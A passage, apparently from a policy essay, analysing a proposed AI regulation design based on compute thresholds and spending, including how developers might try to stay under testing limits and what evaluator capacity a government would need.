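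Of the six developers in the table, the first and third would need a framework because of their spending. The other four would have full duties only if their models failed the test. Sacks's start-up would have to pay for a test, but not for a framework or an annual audit unless its model proved dangerous. V4 Pro would need testing whether its final total was 9.7 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25, so a developer would gain nothing by stopping just below 10^25.

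Under this design, a developer could still try to stay under 10^24 FLOP, for example by distilling a specialised model for biology or hacking. Staying under that limit without losing useful abilities would be harder, but a specialised model needs fewer of them. The government would also need enough evaluators to test many more models than the present laws cover, and a way to find developers that had not come forward.
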